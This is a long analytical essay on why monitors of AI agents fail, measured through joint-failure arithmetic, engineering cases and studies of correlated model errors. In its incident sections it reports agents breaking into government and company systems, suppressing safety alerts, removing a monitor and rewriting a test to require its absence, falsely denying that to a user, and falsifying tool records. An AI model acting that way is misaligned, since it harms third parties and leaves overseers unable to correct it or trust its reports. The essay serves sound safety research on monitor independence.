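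Outlook India reports that Transluce, an outside research group, found signs that an AI agent, apparently from OpenAI, made a crude attempt to hack the website of the US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights. The attempt failed, and the department found no damage. Transluce also found activity on other government systems, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. Only comparing the sites' logs with the agents' transcripts could settle who was responsible, so the owners of those records would have to talk to each other.

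### Alerts seen and misread

Finally, a person may receive the alert but draw the wrong conclusion from it, as happened after the port sweep. The mistake can also be in how they classify the incident. OpenAI writes that it at first understood the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security incident, because the agents had compromised a platform. It now attributes the breach to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

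The label affects what people do next. Responders to a security incident find and fix the vulnerability, but if they treat the event as misalignment, they also ask what else the same models have been doing, and to whom. OpenAI's broader review has since led it to notify dozens of third parties. The history around an alert, such as earlier alerts about the same agents and what became of them, is therefore more useful to a responder than the alert itself.

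### Which misses would a better detector fix?

A rough test is to imagine a careful person with unlimited time reading everything the operator has stored. If that person would find the problem, the operator needs a better detector. If the stored data doesn't contain the evidence, the operator needs another sensor. If someone did find the problem and nothing happened, the fault lies with people or with the authority they had.

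| Cause of the miss | Signal that could catch it | Main thing to change |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor received the activity | Network logs at the boundary; number of runs against number of records | Sensors |
| Permitted access, unintended purpose | Tool-call records next to the request | Detector |
| Harmless steps that add up | The full trajectory, including history behind summaries | Detector |
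| Conduct spread over several agents | Events grouped by shared page, account or server | Detector, with records in one place |
| Well-formed but wrong actions | The executed argument against the request | Detector |
| Omissions | Expected events that are missing from the record | Detector, sometimes the harness |
| Effects on someone else's systems | Logs and reports from the affected party | Sensors outside the company, and contacts |
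| Alerts seen and misread | Earlier alerts and decisions about the same agents | People |

For five of the eight rows, the main fix is a better detector, which is encouraging because a company can improve its detectors without anyone else's help. But the events in the eight rows aren't equally common or serious, and nobody has published enough data to weight them.

### Two breaches found by looking back

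In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

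According to OpenAI's later email to the government, the agent got in by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

A retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, rather than an alert, brought the breach to light, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The company did not tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public at 2:42 a.m., and agency staff first saw it in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials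 learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

| Stage | Dates (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| Email to confirmed vulnerability | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

A better detector at OpenAI could have shortened only the first stage, because the other 34 days or more passed after the company knew about the breach. The detector would have had evidence to examine, since OpenAI found the breach in a review of its own past runs. The portal's owner also missed the intrusion. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect it.

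According to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Anthropic also discovered its own breaches in retrospect, when it checked its past cybersecurity evaluations only after OpenAI's trouble became public. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. The models hadn't needed to escape the test environment, which was supposed to be sealed but had open internet access because of a miscommunication.

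The models at first mistook the real companies for part of the exercise. One realised its mistake and stopped. Another uploaded a malicious software package, which passed security scans and was downloaded 15 times. Anadolu Agency's report on Anthropic's 30 July disclosure, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the misconfigured evaluations back to April, so the oldest had gone unexamined for three to four months. After OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic found and published its own cases within nine days.

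That speed suggests the evidence was fairly easy to find. A live detector might still have struggled because an attack on a server looked like part of the test, as with the port sweep. A network log showing traffic to the outside world would have exposed the mistake without anyone having to interpret the agent's behaviour.

### Misses that arise between teams and policies

A miscommunication about internet access isn't a fault in any one component. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) look for problems like this using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They use public documents to reconstruct a generic AI company, including its coding agents, monitors, reviewers and safety officers, and ask how control could fail even if every part works.

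The public documents name no owner for some duties, including maintaining the policy on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. They name an executive who may approve a model's internal deployment before its audit is complete, but nobody with the power to cut a deployment back. The companies may well have such people and not mention them. If they don't, an alert can reach someone who understands it without reaching anyone allowed to act on it.

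Timing can cause a miss too. A signal can sit in a queue, or the company's procedure for stopping an agent can take too long. Where monitors read sessions only after they end, a warning about a piece of code could arrive after a human reviewer has accepted the code.

Their most interesting findings concern safeguards that weaken through normal use. Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while agents produce more code. Each decision is sensible at the time, but they all loosen control because they respond to the same pressure to work faster. Because one set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the code review and the alert thresholds, several layers can weaken together.

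A new model can suddenly weaken a company's monitors if the company calibrated them on the old one. For example, Astra's shorter chains of thought made OpenAI's monitors less effective.

Reviewers can also lose their independence from the agent without noticing. An agent submits its code with an explanation, which the reviewer usually reads before or alongside the code. In the repair job, a note that the agent had "removed an obsolete test" might lead the developer to confirm that the test was gone, when she should be asking whether it was obsolete. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time is prone to this. As agents write more of a company's tests, their habits also gradually become part of the standard by which the company judges later work.

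These failure patterns are unconfirmed. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's operations, and they used language models to suggest some of the patterns. Their analysis of gradual weakening also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job, so it leaves out agents that deliberately evade their monitors. A single assessment can establish that a safeguard exists but not whether it has been weakening, so companies could test for these patterns by tracking a few figures over time, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the delay between alert and intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

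## What it means for a monitor to be independent

As Carlucci and colleagues warn, an agent's permissions, the review of its code and the alert thresholds can all loosen together if one set of policies governs them. A company in that position has three safeguards on paper and fewer in practice. How many fewer depends on how independent the safeguards are, and people use that word about monitors in at least five senses:

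- Statistical independence: the failure of one layer doesn't change the chance that the other fails.
- Physical independence: the layers share no component, such as a machine, a network link or a store of passwords.
- Adversarial independence: an intruder or agent that gains control of one layer gains no control of the other.
- Informational independence: the layers work from different evidence and, if they are models, have had different training.
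- Organisational independence: different people configure the layers and decide what to do about an alarm.

Statistical independence determines how often a bad event gets past both layers. The other four are features of the design, which a company can check by reading network diagrams, access lists and job descriptions. They make statistical independence more likely, but none of them guarantees it.

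### One kind without another

Suppose the company that employs our repair-job developer runs its reviewer model in another building, with its own power and network. The reviewer is physically independent of her machine, but it still reads the harness's record. If a script uploads a file and the record shows only that the script ran, running the reviewer elsewhere doesn't help it detect the upload. A kernel sensor on her laptop would supply different evidence, though a single crash could stop both the sensor and the harness.

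The July breach showed that separate systems can lack adversarial independence. OpenAI's security tool wasn't part of the evaluation that the agents were running, but the secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the tool's sensors. Running a monitor on its own machines offers much less protection once an agent has credentials for it.

Systems with different owners can still have the same blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software that requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions but license the same model, and so share its weaknesses. METR's investigation of the July breach had a version of this problem, because the main model it used to read transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models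 behind the attack.

A monitor can also lack independence because of who controls it, even if its evidence is excellent. If the team about to launch an agent also sets the monitor's alert threshold, the team may respond to a deadline by loosening both the agent's permissions and the threshold in the same week.

Ghanem argues that a human reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view no longer errs independently of the machine. He cites an experiment in which making people commit to a judgement before seeing a machine's answer reduced their uncritical reliance on it. A company could apply this to alerts by showing reviewers the evidence before the detector's explanation.

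The risk from sharing a component depends on how often that component fails and how much else fails with it. Two detectors on one server are not physically independent, but if the server almost never fails, the detectors' failures may still be very nearly independent.

### What a shared cause costs

Let C be the event that a constraint fails to stop a bad action, and M the event that the monitor misses that action. Then

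*P(both fail) = P(C) × P(M given C)*

Suppose the constraint fails on 1% of bad actions and the monitor misses 5%. If the two are statistically independent, the monitor still misses 5% of the actions that get past the constraint, so both fail on 0.05% of bad actions, or one in 2,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the constraint's failures also blind the monitor. This could happen if the harness both enforces the permissions and writes the log. In the other nine-tenths of cases the monitor misses its usual 5%, so

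*P(M given C) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145*

and both layers fail on 0.145% of bad actions, about one in 690. That is nearly three times the independent figure.

Improving the monitor does little to fix this. Halving its ordinary miss rate to 2.5% only lowers the joint figure from 0.145% to about 0.12%, and even a monitor whose only misses came from the shared cause would leave it at 0.1%. Removing the shared cause lowers it to 0.05% with the same monitor.

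P(M given C), the quantity that matters here, is easy to overlook in testing. A company that tests its monitor on a general set of bad transcripts measures only P(M). To measure P(M given C), it has to test the monitor on actions that have already got past the constraint.

The phi coefficient is a common measure of dependence between two yes-or-no events. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to failures coded as 1 and successes coded as 0:

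*φ = [P(C and M) − P(C) × P(M)] / √[P(C) × (1 − P(C)) × P(M) × (1 − P(M))]*

φ is 0 when the events are independent and 1 when the layers always fail together. In the example with the shared harness, φ is only about 0.04, but there are almost three times as many joint failures as there would be if the layers failed independently. Failures are rare in this example, so independent layers would seldom fail together, and even a small excess of joint failures is large by comparison. If each layer failed 10% of the time, the same φ would raise joint failures only from 1% to 1.36%.

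Unequal failure rates also limit how high φ can go. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the formula for this ceiling. In our example the ceiling is about 0.43, so a φ of 0.4 would mean nearly complete dependence. It therefore makes sense to report the joint failure rate alongside φ.

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model instead, which they apply to redundant copies of a part. β is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables all the copies at once. If each of two copies fails with probability Q, then approximately

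*P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²*

With Q at 1% and β at 10%, both copies fail 0.108% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. A third copy lowers this only to about 0.1%, because the term βQ doesn't shrink however many copies the engineer adds. A company that runs five instances of the same reviewer model on the same record will face the same limit.

Neither calculation covers layers that have nothing in common except that they find the same cases hard. Ghanem gives a formula for this, following the statisticians Eckhardt and Lee:

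*P(both miss) = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance*

The covariance measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. Suppose half of all bad actions are easy to spot and half are hard. Two monitors each miss 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, and on any given action they err independently. Each monitor misses 10% overall, but both miss the same action 1.81% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all actions, because nearly all the joint misses come from the hard half. The extra 0.81 percentage points are the covariance, and using separate machines or separate teams would not remove them.

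A second monitor with different weaknesses would remove it. If B missed 19% of the actions that are easy for A and 1% of those that are hard for A, only 0.19% of actions would get past both, fewer than if their misses were independent. Some software reliability theorists have argued that deliberately choosing different methods can achieve this.

### Three engineering cases

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to relieve pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the light showed the electrical command to the valve, not the valve's position, and the command to close had been sent normally. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

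The light worked correctly throughout, but it lacked informational independence. It drew on the same signal that controlled the valve, so it could be right only when the valve worked. The operators had better evidence, because the pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, but they attributed the heat to a leak they already knew about. In an agent deployment, a log entry showing that someone ordered a shutdown is similarly weak evidence that the agent has stopped. After the July breach, OpenAI found a version of its research model still in use days after the supposed shutdown.

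The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 7 December 2021 was a failure of physical independence. AWS rents out computing capacity and runs many of its own support functions on an internal network. An automatic attempt to add capacity set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed the equipment between the internal network and the main one. Live monitoring data depended on the internal network, so engineers lost it when they needed it to find the congestion, and had to work from logs instead. The system for opening support cases relied on the same network, so customers also had trouble reporting problems.

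AWS at least knew something was wrong, because its customers' services were failing. An agent that copies files it shouldn't may not break anything. If the fault that let the agent out also cut off the monitoring data, staff might see no sign of trouble.

US nuclear regulation restricts how much a power reactor's control systems, which keep it running normally, can share with its protection system, which shuts it down when measurements pass a limit. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, gives the rule as General Design Criterion 24, "Separation of Protection and Control Systems". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists it among the requirements relevant to digital systems.

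Despite its title, the criterion allows control and protection systems to share a component, such as a sensor. But if that component fails or someone takes it out of service, the remaining system must still meet every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement for protection. The criterion also requires connections between the two systems to be limited enough that safety isn't significantly impaired.

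This test is also practical for agents. It would allow a harness to enforce permissions and supply records to the monitor, as long as the monitor could still do its job without the harness. A monitor that reads only harness records fails the test, but one that also receives kernel events and firewall logs might pass if those were enough for it to recognise the events it is meant to catch. However, the test covers the failure of only one component at a time, which suits worn-out equipment better than an agent that may disable several components on purpose.

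### Programs written apart that failed together

The best-known measurement of dependence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be very rare. People make the same argument about layers of monitors, except that one working monitor may be enough to catch an event.

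In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that the researchers had tested extensively.

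Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases.

Students made the same mistakes without copying code. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed, but the first program failed whenever the second did. Being at different universities didn't prevent common faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson thought none of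 the common faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which they had corrected with the help of an earlier experiment.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that one can't calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently. They allowed that the technique may still work, but its supporters criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of the critics had described their work inaccurately.

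*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of five coding harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

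That ratio, 3.7, is lower than the original's ratio of about ten, but this doesn't show that coding agents fail more independently than students. One very poor program accounts for more than half of all individual failures, which inflates the number of coincidences expected by chance. The pairs of programs are clearer evidence. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs came from different harnesses.

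Most of this comes from one geometry problem. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the program gives the wrong answer. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like an ordinary math mistake. They did find that two other conditions were ambiguous about how to compare angles.

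Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting protects well against one bad program, but if two members of a group share the circle mistake, they outvote the third.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on a broader set of tasks. They used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible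 gain. Changing the model mattered far more than changing the programming language or the prompt, so a company that wants a second opinion should probably start by using a different model.

### Rules and models judging the same actions

Yang measured a setup much closer to a constraint paired with a monitor. He tested five gates, which read an agent's proposed action and decide whether to allow it. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models (three versions of Claude and one model recorded as GPT-5.5). The gates judged 1,119 actions, of which 560 were labeled "block". Allowing one of those 560 counted as a miss.

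| Pair of gates | Miss rate of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The patterns and the model missed almost exactly as many of the same actions as they would if their misses were independent. The two models missed nearly five times as many of the same actions, which gives a φ of about 0.43.

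The other pairs fit this pattern. The median φ was 0.002 or 0.014 for the four pairs that combine the text patterns with a model, depending on how Yang counted requests for human review. It was 0.34 or 0.43 for the six pairs of models, and all six correlations were statistically significant. Yang also converts the results into an equivalent number of independent layers. If requests for review count as misses, two models are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the patterns plus one model are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

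The counting method matters because GPT-5.5 asked for human review on 47 of the 560 actions, and the gate stops those actions only if someone is there to review them. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether he counted reviews as catches. In all five cases, counting them favoured the model that deferred most.

Using a second model from another company made little difference in Yang's test. The added DeepSeek model failed together with the others about as much as the Claude models did among themselves. The operator also may not know which model is judging. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 supplied the answers in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field in the record of each call. A company that had measured its monitor's independence could lose it through such a substitution without noticing.

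The models may miss the same actions because they reason alike or because some actions are hard for any gate to judge. Yang tried to separate these explanations by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many gates outside the pair missed it. Shared difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses. The figure was highest when the score counted only other models' misses, and fell when he added the text patterns, whose misses reveal little about which actions are hard for models. Yang concludes that his data can't determine the share. The remainder doesn't prove that the models reason alike, because an imperfect difficulty score doesn't capture all of the difficulty.

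A correlation near zero in a small sample doesn't establish independence, so Yang chose a stricter test before collecting the new verdicts. It used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one gate misses an action when the other misses it, divided by the odds when the other catches it. Independent gates have a ratio of 1, and the test required each pairing of the patterns with a model to have a ratio clearly between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed after correction for multiple tests. For the patterns and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with ratios from 0.31 to 10. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang discarded it because a pair of models that plainly failed together also passed.

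Supporting a figure like the one in our worked example would take a much larger sample. To show with 95% confidence that two layers jointly miss fewer than 0.05% of bad actions, a tester would need about 6,000 representative bad actions with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli raised this problem for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the extremely low failure rates such software needs, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

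The text patterns also call for caution because all three sets of actions came from the project that built them. Engineers had tuned the patterns on one set and added missing ones after testing on another. Yang also ran the gates on 558 risky shell snippets from another team. Every gate missed most of them, and the pairs of patterns and model fell only about midway between complete dependence and independence. This result is the least affected by how the patterns were developed, and it is clearly weaker than the main one. The tests also didn't include an attacker trying to get past both gates. Statistical independence always refers to a particular mix of cases, and someone who knows both gates can choose cases that both will miss.

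An independent layer can also perform poorly. The patterns missed 46 of 87 actions involving cloud services, which they weren't designed for. Yang then added a pack of cloud patterns, which reduced the overall miss rate of the patterns from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. But the pack caught nothing that any group of three models had let through. A new monitor's contribution depends on what the existing layers miss, which its own accuracy score doesn't measure.

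### Shared weaknesses from training

Models from different companies may fail together partly because the companies train them in similar ways. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven alignment methods, which are ways to make a model behave as people intend. They asked whether each could fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that deceives its trainers early on.

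Three of the methods fit easily into how companies already build models: people rate the model's answers, a second model rates them, or a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai's table, all three can fail under the same five conditions, and the last two have exactly the same weaknesses. Six of the seven methods share the weakness that a model may behave well in training but apply the wrong lesson in new situations.

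Some pairs of methods have far fewer weaknesses in common. AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, shares only one with representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two. In their extreme example, ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated, but only once in ten billion times if they were independent.

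Dung and Mai base their analysis on argument and call it exploratory. Their table records whether a method has a real chance of failing under a condition, so two methods can share an entry without failing on the same occasion. The table also contradicts the text in places. For example, the text describes iterated amplification, in which people divide hard tasks into pieces for weaker models, as possibly vulnerable to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as vulnerable to neither.

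Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their comparison but regard it as a promising extra layer because it works so differently from training. That is a good argument for a firewall log or a fixed rule, which no alignment method has shaped, but a weaker one for a reviewer model. If the agent and its reviewer both learned from human ratings, the same flaw in those ratings could lead the agent to cut a corner and the reviewer to approve it. Dung and Mai also list collusion as a weakness of methods in which one model rates another, and a reviewer model could collude with the agent it judges in much the same way.

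## The argument for independent monitors, premise by premise

Separate machines, separate evidence and separate owners all cost something. The argument that an AI company should pay for them has four premises:

1. Some constraints will fail.
2. The harm that follows depends on how soon someone notices.
3. A monitor that shares a component with a constraint is likeliest to fail at the moment the constraint does.
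4. A capable agent pursuing a goal may reach components that are shared or that it can edit, whether or not it means to weaken the monitoring.

The conclusion is that monitors should fail independently of constraints.

The first three premises would also hold for a chemical plant. The fourth is specific to agents, which, unlike a stuck valve, can alter the alarm that reports their failure. The conclusion also depends on an assumption, usually unstated, that separation is worth its cost and that the same money wouldn't do more good elsewhere.

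### Some constraints will fail

In July, agents escaped their sandboxes through a package server that OpenAI had connected to the internet only for downloading and installing packages. Testing a model in advance also doesn't reliably show which constraints it will get around. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured.

Some jobs allow nearly perfect isolation, so a sceptic could argue that these constraints were poor and should be replaced with better ones. If an agent needs only files that someone has copied onto the machine beforehand, the machine doesn't need a network connection, and an operator who can arrange this should. But the agent in the repair job has to fetch a library from somewhere, and OpenAI's agents had access to the package server for the same reason. An engineer has to secure every opening that makes an agent useful, and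 each one adds a chance of error.

If a company relies on 100 constraints, and each has a 99% chance of holding for a year, the chance that all of them hold is about 37% (0.99 to the hundredth power), assuming they fail independently. The premise is only that at least one will probably fail. The company may also not know which constraint has failed, as when Anthropic ran cyber evaluations in a supposedly sealed environment that had open internet access.

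### Harm grows until the agent stops

A simple way to write the harm from a failed constraint is

*H = H₀ + r × T*

H₀ is the damage the agent does before anyone could react, r is the further damage per hour, and T is the number of hours until someone stops the agent. Detecting the failure sooner reduces only T.

When the repair agent uploads the settings file to a public site, it exposes the password at once, but a stranger still has to find it, log in and copy the customer database. The developer will probably lose nothing more if she changes the password within ten minutes, but she may have lost the whole database if she finds out after a week. The damage per hour can also rise as the agent gains access, as it did at Hugging Face.

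For some actions, though, H₀ is nearly all of the harm. A payment to a fraudster, or a deleted database with no backup, may be as bad after a minute as after a month. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, warns that the company's monitoring runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each action before it happens. An action may therefore be complete before the monitoring identifies a concern, and stopping the agent won't undo it. OpenAI advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

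That advice is sound, and it narrows the premise. Monitors are most useful when damage accumulates or repeats, but constraints have to prevent the damage when a single act does all of it. Damage does often repeat, however. For example, an agent that has deleted one database by mistake may be about to delete four more for the same reason.

T also keeps running after the alert. The responders who explained the port sweep on 27 June noticed it early, but this didn't help because the run continued.

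### Shared components fail at a bad moment

A monitor that depends on the same component as a constraint may work well on most days, but it stops working when that component fails, which is when the operator needs it. In 2021, AWS engineers lost their live monitoring data to the same congestion they were trying to find. In the worked example of a shared harness, one common cause nearly tripled the share of bad actions that got past both layers.

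Sharing a layer between an agent and its monitor can sometimes make a system safer. If one harness both runs the agent's tool calls and records them, a crash that stops the recording also stops the agent. Engineers call this failing closed. A separate recorder could crash by itself and leave the agent running unobserved.

When a component shared by the agent and its monitor crashes, the agent stops too, but a shared component can also fail in ways that leave the agent running. A stolen password, a loose permission or an edited settings file usually gives the agent more freedom. The premise therefore holds for components that can fail while the agent keeps running. An engineer who wants the monitor to share a component with the agent should first check that the component's failure would stop the agent.

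There is little direct evidence from agents. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package server that several constraints depended on. OpenAI's security tools apparently didn't depend on it, and one of them reported the port sweep the next day. This is a modest example of separate monitoring that kept working after the constraints had failed. The breach includes no example of a shared monitor failing along with its constraint, so the support for this half of the premise comes from other industries and from the arithmetic.

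### Agents that edited the monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company's report, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases in detail.

In the earlier case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from a Slack channel into evaluation tasks, and told it not to post in Slack while it searched. The evaluation pipeline had its own misalignment monitor, a program that looks for AI models acting against people's wishes. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), this monitor couldn't save its findings to a database, which stopped the work. The researcher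 told the agent to change where the findings went and rerun the job.

The agent gave the repair to a subagent, a second agent under its direction. At first both thought the ban on messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and the subagent warned against silencing them. Then the parent agent changed its position and ordered the alerts turned off. The subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists and set the pipeline to require that alerts be suppressed before it could save any result. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no alert reached a person. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* adds that the instruction was 82 messages old when the agent extended it to cover the alerts.

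Three days later, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy a serving path, the code that handles requests to a model, from a reference version into the user's program. The user wanted the existing tools left alone. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor, even temporarily. When Astra handed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, which had no monitor configured. Both agents read the softer wording as permission to drop the monitor. The migration removed it and replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.

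Astra reported the work finished and mentioned none of this. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra answered that it "did not remove an enabled monitor", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI classes the answer as false, though the word "enabled" might allow a technical defence. Mynavi News reports that Astra had recognised the new code would omit monitoring and had judged the result favourably.

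Neither agent switched off the monitor that was watching it. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams wrote that Astra removed the monitoring integration "from the user's code". The monitor in the Slack case belonged to the evaluation pipeline. SMARTmania reports that monitoring of the coding agents runs out of their reach, in the service that processes their requests to the model. Headlines such as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* are therefore wrong, and the ABC News headline is wrong for the same reason. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* concludes that such systems are vulnerable to the agents they monitor, which is more than these two cases show.

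These cases still support the premise, which is about components an agent can reach. The monitoring in code the agents could edit stopped working, while the monitoring in the model service apparently continued. OpenAI detected each case on the day it happened, presumably in part because of the monitoring in the model service. The result is what the argument predicts, though this is a natural comparison and not an experiment.

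The premise doesn't depend on an agent's intent, because an alert that reaches nobody is useless whatever the reason for suppressing it. Neither agent was attacking anything, and both incidents may have been bugs of the kind ordinary code review exists to catch. Two incidents are admittedly few for a company running agents on this scale, but Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has also seen several agents, themselves still monitored, launch new deployments with monitoring turned off.

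Intent matters more for what could happen next. An agent that misreads an instruction may weaken monitoring where someone soon notices, while one that wanted to avoid monitoring would look for places where nobody would notice. OpenAI hasn't settled which of these it is dealing with. It suggests the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed on with the task without understanding why monitoring mattered, but it is also testing for a propensity to evade monitoring. Its planned tests include paired evaluations, repeated runs from the same point in a conversation, and probes of the models' internal activations. A paired evaluation could, for example, compare how an agent treats a monitor that blocks its work and some other broken program in the same position. OpenAI already accepts that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial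 conditions.

Agents can also tamper with evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July breach contained some falsified tool records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. If both are right, the agents could not alter the records that mattered most. But OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts it observed, and it would be least likely to observe a successful one.

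### Distance costs visibility

The premises hold up reasonably well, but the conclusion has problems. A monitor that stops relying on the harness loses some of the readable context there, the same trade-off Garfinkel and Rosenblum faced.

OpenAI's monitoring for customers has a similar limit. It runs on OpenAI's side, where a customer's agent presumably can't edit it, but what it can do depends on how the customer's software sends requests. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* lists three cases. If requests use features that let the system recognise them as parts of one conversation, it can monitor them and block further execution. Without those features, it can monitor the requests and send alerts but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. The system doesn't monitor requests sent through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still apply. A programmer or coding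 agent who moved a product to that interface could therefore lose the monitoring without changing any monitoring settings.

The operator needs one monitor inside the harness, which shows what the agent was asked to do, and at least one outside, which keeps recording if the inside one fails. The operator can also compare their records. Suppose the harness log has one entry for a script that ran successfully, and the firewall log shows 40 megabytes going to an unfamiliar address in the same second. Neither entry is alarming alone, but together they are a good reason to inspect the script.

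### A second system is also a second target

An independent monitor needs machines and staff, and if it includes a reviewer model, it also needs a lot of computing power. The monitor must hold or read the agents' transcripts, which can contain passwords and private data, so anyone who breaks into the monitor gets access to them. If it can stop agents, an intruder could use it to stop all of them. The monitor can also do harm by stopping an agent by mistake. OpenAI, for example, offers customers no general way to resume a conversation that its misalignment monitoring has stopped.

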